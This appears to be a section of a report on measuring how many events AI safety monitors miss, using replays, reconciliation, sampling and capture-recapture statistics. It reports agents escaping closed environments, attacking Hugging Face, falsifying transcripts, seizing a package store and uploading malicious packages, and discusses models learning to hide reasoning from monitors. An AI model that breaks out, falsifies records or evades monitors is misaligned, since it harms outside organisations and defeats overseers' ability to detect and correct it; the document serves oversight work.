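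A replay of stored records also skips the first stages of the pipeline. In July, OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running on the evaluation at all, so a better monitor would have made no difference. The replay shows only what the new system does with records once it has them. An injected event could test whether the system would receive records from the next such evaluation.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI's belief that the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity". A replay doesn't test whether responders would have used that time, and they didn't use the time they had after the 27 June alert.

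### Was the monitor built for the test?

The Hugging Face replay is a weaker test because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitor. The monitor might detect messages hidden in a package store but miss messages hidden in a calendar. OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself, and no one has published an independent validation of it.

The replay is still useful, although the objection is right about what a pass proves. A monitor that failed on its own incident would clearly be inadequate, so the test could have revealed a problem. The replay also works as a regression test, because a later change to the monitor might stop it from recognising the old case. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) takes a similar view of evaluations built from known failures. They help to track whether old problems return, but how well their results carry over to unfamiliar situations is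 an open question.

There is some evidence that gains on evaluations derived from incidents carry over to real use. OpenAI reported in its July post that they had led to safer behaviour there, though it gave no figures. The blogger thezvi responded in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that learning from incidents can work if developers find the underlying problem, but that patching marginal issues one after another means "sitting on a time bomb". Replaying the original incident can't show which kind of repair was made, because both would pass.

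A fairer test uses incidents that the monitor's developers haven't seen. With 12 past incidents, a team could use eight to improve its monitor and keep four for the test. Even if the monitor caught all four, the lower bound on its detection rate would be only 47%, so most teams will have too few real incidents for a strong result. Varying the details of one incident produces more cases, but they aren't independent.

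The September escape, which OpenAI's monitor flagged within 15 minutes, avoids part of the problem because it was a new event on a live system. But it resembled the July incident, in which an agent also found a way onto the internet from a closed environment. It is also only one case, and the public might never have heard of it if the monitor had missed it. Even with many successful detections, a team can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how many events the monitor missed.

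Any replay result also needs a false alarm rate, because a monitor that alerted the security team about every evaluation would have caught the Hugging Face agents even sooner. To show that its monitor is more selective than that, OpenAI would have to report how many alerts the same version raises on ordinary activity.

### What US agencies ask for

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

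The agencies ask these organisations to test their controls before deployment and to have both people and AI systems try to defeat them. They advise using AI systems for this only where an action outside the test's limits couldn't harm critical systems. The practice on testing controls doesn't specify a number of tests or a detection rate, so a company could follow it with one successful trial. By the formula, one success rules out only detection rates below 5%.

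According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should red-team their monitors and have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. The natural way to test such a policy is fault injection, in which the team stops the monitor on a copy of the system and checks whether the agents stop too.

The agencies also suggest placing canaries where agents have no reason to go. A canary is bait, such as a fake password that raises an alert when anyone uses it. It can detect an escape that no other rule covers. But a canary that has never raised an alert may be disconnected, so the team has to test it from time to time by using the fake password.

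Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that monitors, logging, network allow-lists and shutdown mechanisms work. For a stricter check than FirstEnergy's in 2003, they could inject an event and wait for it to appear in the count, then try to reach a forbidden address and confirm that the attempt fails.

Drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting are the practice most relevant to OpenAI's missed warnings. In a drill, on-call staff might receive an alert about network scanning during a cyber evaluation, like the one on 27 June. The organisers would record how long the staff take to stop the run and whether they tell the people in charge of other evaluations.

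## How can the number of missed events be estimated?

Injected events show how a pipeline handles cases that the team invented. To estimate how many real events the pipeline missed, the team needs another source of information about the same activity, such as a network log or a person who reads the transcripts the monitor did not flag.

### Records in, records out

The cheapest check is reconciliation, which compares two counts that ought to agree. Within a pipeline, every record that enters a stage should leave it, be dropped or still be waiting there:

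records in = records out + records dropped + records waiting

Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, provides most of these numbers for its own pipeline. It counts records as they enter, after routing and as they leave for storage, and it breaks down the records it didn't store by reason. If 1,000,000 records enter in a day, 940,000 leave for storage, 52,000 are dropped and 3,000 are still waiting, then 5,000 have disappeared without any part of the pipeline reporting a loss. These figures are invented, as are all numbers in this section that don't come from a named source.

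The count of dropped records wouldn't have revealed the missed events. One of Dynatrace's sample queries shows 0% unstored records when it finds no data on them, so missing data can look like zero loss. Filling gaps with zeros in Prometheus carries the same risk. Comparing the records that went in with those that came out would show how many are missing.

Totals can also match by accident. If a stage loses 5,000 records and sends another 5,000 twice, its input and output counts will still be equal. It is safer to give each record a unique ID and compare the list of IDs entering the stage with the list leaving it.

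### A second record that the agent can't change

An outside record can reveal events that never entered the pipeline. A company's firewall, for example, can log every connection from its agents' machines to the internet, including those from a script an agent wrote. If the firewall logged 1,240 connections in a week and the team can trace 1,180 of them to the agents' transcripts, it has 60 left to investigate. Some will probably be harmless, such as automatic software updates, so 60 is not an estimate of the number of violations.

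A team can also use its provider's bill to estimate missed events. If the provider charges for 500 million tokens and the stored transcripts contain 460 million, the team has no transcript for 8% of its tokens, provided both counts treat cached tokens the same way. Liu recalculated HAL's costs from HAL's own logs and found a mistake in the addition, but this check could not have revealed a model call that HAL had never logged, because the call would have been missing from both totals.

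The system being checked must also be unable to alter the second record. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated (around 90 of about 1,300), always on a small scale.

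All of these transcripts came from agents that had used the secret message board, so 7% isn't an estimate for agents in general. It may be too low even for this group, because the investigators had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small fraction of the activity. If a team checked its violation count against such transcripts, the two could match and both be wrong. The logs of OpenAI's package store wouldn't have been a safe comparison either, because agents gained administrator control of it that month.

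### Sample ratio mismatch

Website experiments have a built-in check for missing records. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows half its users version A of a page and the other half version B, then compares how they behave. The two groups should be about the same size. If the analysis contains far more users from one group than chance would explain, the experiment has a sample ratio mismatch, and something has probably removed or misassigned users.

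Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test at its news site MSN, where a team increased the number of rotating cards in an image display from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall, but the group sizes didn't match. An investigation found that some users had engaged so much with the 16-card version that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. After the team fixed the problem, the result reversed.

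The usual test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the two groups. If 1,000 users split 600 to 400 when 500 were expected in each group, the result is 100²/500 + 100²/500 = 40. SRM Checker's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the makers of a browser extension for this test, gives the probability of so uneven a split as about 0.00000000025, or one in four billion. The percentages alone can mislead:

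| Group A | Group B | Test result | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 4 | about 5% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | one in four billion |
| 51,000 | 49,000 | 40 | one in four billion |

Microsoft raises a warning when the probability is below 0.0005, so only about one sound experiment in 2,000 triggers a false alarm. It found a mismatch in about 6% of its experiments. At LinkedIn, the figure was once about 10% among experiments that analysed only users who met some condition. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan et al., 2019) sorts the causes by the stage at which they arise, including assigning users, processing logs and choosing which users to analyse.

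A safety team can use the same test when it gives half of its agents, chosen at random, a new instruction. If it ends up with 51,000 transcripts from one half and 49,000 from the other, it should find out why before comparing violations between the two halves. Equal counts don't rule out missing transcripts, because a pipeline that loses 30% of the transcripts from each half leaves the ratio at 50:50.

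### Reading what the monitor ignored

None of these checks detects an event if its transcript is in storage but the monitor failed to flag it. To estimate how many such events there are, someone has to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

Take a month with 1,000,000 transcripts. The monitor flags 1,000, and reviewers confirm 400 of them as violations. The team then picks 2,000 of the 999,000 unflagged transcripts at random, and readers find violations in two of them. If the rest of the unflagged transcripts are similar:

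missed = 999,000 × 2 / 2,000 = 999

recall = 400 / (400 + 999) = 29%

The team would have estimated 400 violations from its flags alone, but the best estimate is about 1,400. That estimate rests on only two unflagged transcripts that contained violations. The 95% range for the share of unflagged transcripts with a violation is about 0.012% to 0.36%, which means roughly 120 to 3,600 missed violations and a recall between 10% and 77%. If the team read 20,000 unflagged transcripts and found 20 violations, the estimate would stay the same, but the range for recall would narrow to between 21% and 40%. Reading that many transcripts would take more than 3,000 hours at ten minutes each.

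The calculation also assumes that readers notice every violation in what they read. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested this assumption in *Catching One in Five*, using an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two people independently read the same 80 test conversations. One reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, and they agreed on only 8. The second reader flagged about half of the conversations that the first did. If readers in the example above also noticed only half of the violations, the number missed would be about 2,000 and recall would be 17%.

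Reading conversations can also uncover a broken stage that no statistic would identify. The ordering agent had an AI grader and an automatic pass-or-fail check. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check failed none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the grader noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check never used the grader's notes or scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or gave no response, or if a fixed rule in the code was broken. The scenarios deliberately included many difficult orders, so the number of defects is a poor guide to how often ordinary customers would encounter them, but the missing connection would affect those customers' conversations too.

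### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A team that can't read thousands of transcripts every month may want to reuse error rates it has already measured. If people check every flag, it can divide the confirmed violations by the monitor's recall. If nobody checks the flags, the team also needs the monitor's specificity, the share of harmless transcripts that it leaves unflagged. Some flags come from real events and the rest are false alarms:

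flag rate = event rate × recall + (1 − event rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the event rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders:

event rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

With a flag rate of 1%, a recall of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.998, the event rate is 0.008 / 0.498, or 1.6%, which is about 16,000 events in a million transcripts. The monitor catches about 8,000 of them, and the other 2,000 or so of its 10,000 flags are false alarms.

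With a flag rate of 0.1%, the same formula gives an event rate of −0.2%. A monitor with a specificity of 0.998 should flag about 0.2% of harmless transcripts, so false alarms alone should have produced more flags than this. In a million transcripts, the shortfall can't be chance, so the monitor's specificity on these transcripts must be higher than the team thought. If it were 0.9995, the formula would give an event rate of 0.1%.

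When events are rare, the corrected event rate is extremely sensitive to specificity, which is hard to measure precisely. One false alarm in 500 harmless transcripts gives an estimated specificity of 0.998, with a 95% range of about 0.989 to 0.99995. If 1% of transcripts are flagged and recall is 0.5, the corrected event rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 2%.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studied how often language models recommend products that aren't in a catalogue, using an AI judge to check the titles. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

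*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It instead replaced any negative corrected rate with zero. The corrected rate is negative whenever the model labels fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, because 3.2% is its estimated false alarm rate. That estimate comes from three mistakes in 94 labelled pairs, so the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. A zero produced this way means the correction couldn't separate truly similar pairs from false alarms. The study calculates confidence intervals, and readers need to see the interval beside the zero.

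Graders that mark answers as correct or incorrect have the same problem at less extreme rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model answers half of the questions correctly, its reported score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. If it answers 90% correctly, its reported score is 84%. The reported score is too high when the model's true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

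Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in recall and specificity. Their formula can help a safety team decide what to label. In the example with a 1.6% event rate, if the team labels equal numbers of violations and harmless transcripts, uncertainty in specificity adds about 30 times as much to the variance as uncertainty in recall does. Most of the labelling should therefore go to harmless transcripts.

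The correction also becomes unreliable when its denominator, recall + specificity − 1, is close to zero. This value is exactly zero for a detector that flags at random. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured it for AI graders on biology questions. One grader, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate shifts the corrected result by about 11 points.

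The gap between the two values also matters because teams like to save money by labelling one model's outputs and reusing the error rates for another. On the biology questions, a comparison that used the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence. A company that measures its monitor's error rates on this year's agents should expect the same risk when it applies them to next year's. Fiedler found a method called PPI++ more stable. It averages human labels on a sample of the model's own outputs and uses the grader only to adjust that average, so each new model needs new labels.

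### The rule of three

If the monitor raises no flags, the numerator is specificity − 1, which can't be positive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true rate from a monitor that raises no flags. A count of zero can still set an upper limit on the rate, but only if the monitor would have caught some of the events.

If each transcript has a probability p of containing an event, independently of the others, the chance of finding none in n transcripts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

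(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives the rule of three, p = 3/n. If careful readers find no violations in 3,000 random transcripts, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. A million transcripts could still contain as many as 1,000 violations.

A detector that catches only a share d of events sees them at a rate of p × d, so the limit becomes:

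p = 3 / (n × d)

For a monitor that reads a million transcripts and flags none, the limit depends heavily on d:

| End-to-end detection rate | Upper limit on events per million transcripts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3 |
| 26% | 12 |
| 1% | 300 |
| Possibly 0% | None |

The coffee-ordering agent shows why the rule needs d. Its automatic check failed none of 100 conversations, so the plain rule suggests that at most 3% of them had defects, but reviewers had found 23 defects in those conversations. Zhang and colleagues also apply the rule to the missed defects and calculate that a check which missed all 23 has a recall of at most 13%. The calculation is sound, but their inspection of the code gave more direct evidence, because a check that never receives the grader's scores can't respond to them.

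Injected events can provide a lower limit for d. If all 20 are counted, d is probably at least 86%, and the upper limit on real events rises from 3 to about 3.5 per million. The limit for d and the original limit of 3 per million each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the new limit is at least 90%, not 95%. The new limit also holds only if real violations are as easy to detect as the injected ones.

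The rule also helps a team decide which transcripts to read. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example gave scores from 40 to 69 to 9,000 of the unflagged transcripts and lower scores to the other 990,000. The team reads 1,000 from each group. It finds 80 violations in the higher-scoring group, which suggests 720 among the 9,000. It finds none in the lower-scoring group, but the upper limit there is 3/1,000, or almost 3,000 violations. The number of violations in the lower-scoring group is much less certain, so most of the additional reading should go there.

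### Comparing two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, capture-recapture, also works for events that two detectors find separately.

Suppose a monitor finds 60 violations, staff report 20, and 15 are on both lists. The monitor found 15 of the 20 that staff reported, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all violations, the total is 60 / 0.75 = 80. In general:

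total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

The two lists together contain 60 + 20 − 15 = 65 different violations, so about 15 remain undiscovered. The 95% range for the total is roughly 65 to 95, accounting only for chance.

This range is valid only if a violation that one detector finds is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. That is often false. The same three counts could come from a company with 200 violations:

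| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Found by the monitor | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Reported by staff | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Found by both | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The monitor catches 75% of the obvious violations and 19% of the subtle ones, but staff report only obvious ones. OpenAI's comparison with employees' reports has the same weakness. If every event on one list is also on the other, the formula's estimate of the total equals the number of events on the longer list, as if that list were complete.

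The estimate can also be too high. If employees don't report cases the monitor has already flagged, the overlap shrinks. With 10 employee reports and 5 matches, the formula gives 120. Poor matching has the same effect, for example when an employee's report doesn't identify the session and the team counts one violation as two.

For the two people who read the ordering agent's conversations, the formula gives 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations. They had found 16 between them (Zhang and colleagues judged one of their eight disagreements not to be a genuine missed defect). This implies that about one defect escaped both readers, but that estimate is probably too low. The readers worked from the same transcripts and written definitions, so a defect that was hard for one to see was probably hard for the other.

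Capture-recapture is most useful when the detectors work in different ways, such as a model that reads transcripts and a firewall that logs connections. When both detectors tend to find the same easy cases, a team can treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

### Searching old records again

A team that improves its monitor can rerun it on past transcripts, if the team kept them, to find events the old version missed. This also prevents a false trend. If the old monitor found 40 violations in June and the new one finds 100 in July, violations seem to have more than doubled. If the new monitor also finds 95 in June's transcripts, the real increase was about 5%, and the old monitor caught at most 42% of June's violations.

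Anthropic ran a search of this kind after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

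Nobody counted these events when they happened. Anthropic and the partner that built the evaluations didn't know about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

A random sample would probably have missed them too, since 2,000 runs drawn from the 141,006 would have an 8% chance of including any of the six. A targeted search is far better at finding events this rare, but it finds only what its designers think to look for, in the records they think to include.

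In a second post, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic reported that its first search had not covered a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, three months before the earliest incident Anthropic had reported in July.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of subagents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

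This is much stronger evidence than the July search, mainly because of its coverage, but it is weaker evidence about recall. By the formula for injected events, finding four out of four known cases only rules out recall below 47%, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. It could have learned more by hiding artificial incidents among the 481 million transcripts and counting how many came through both stages. The total of four also leaves out any less serious cases and an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

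Another of Anthropic's tests shows why a reviewer's recall can't be assumed to be high. The company ran new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the three incidents from July. The monitors missed the incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. The model had written in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, and the monitors concluded from this that no real harm was taking place. A record of the upload from outside the transcript would not have depended on that reasoning.

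OpenAI's retrospective search, disclosed in May 2026, looked for a mistake in training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers try to keep the model's private reasoning hidden from the grader. Otherwise, the model might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and monitors that rely on that reasoning would miss more misbehaviour.

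Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI built a system to detect graded reasoning automatically, ran it on earlier training runs, and found that graders had been given the reasoning of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models. The two percentages may not be comparable, because it isn't clear what part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training the 1.5% refers to.

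Counting the affected attempts was easier than measuring the damage. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and that a measure of how easily the models could be monitored stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed that serious harm was unlikely, but noted that these tests could miss a rare effect. For example, a model might have mentioned dangerous goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, received lower scores for it and learned to stop mentioning them. That would be 0.1% of 1.5% of all attempts, or 15 per million (the review mistakenly gives a figure ten times as high). Redwood put the chance that training had suppressed such signs at perhaps 3%. If training did suppress them, later searches of the models' reasoning could find nothing even with a perfect detector, because the models would not have written the evidence down.
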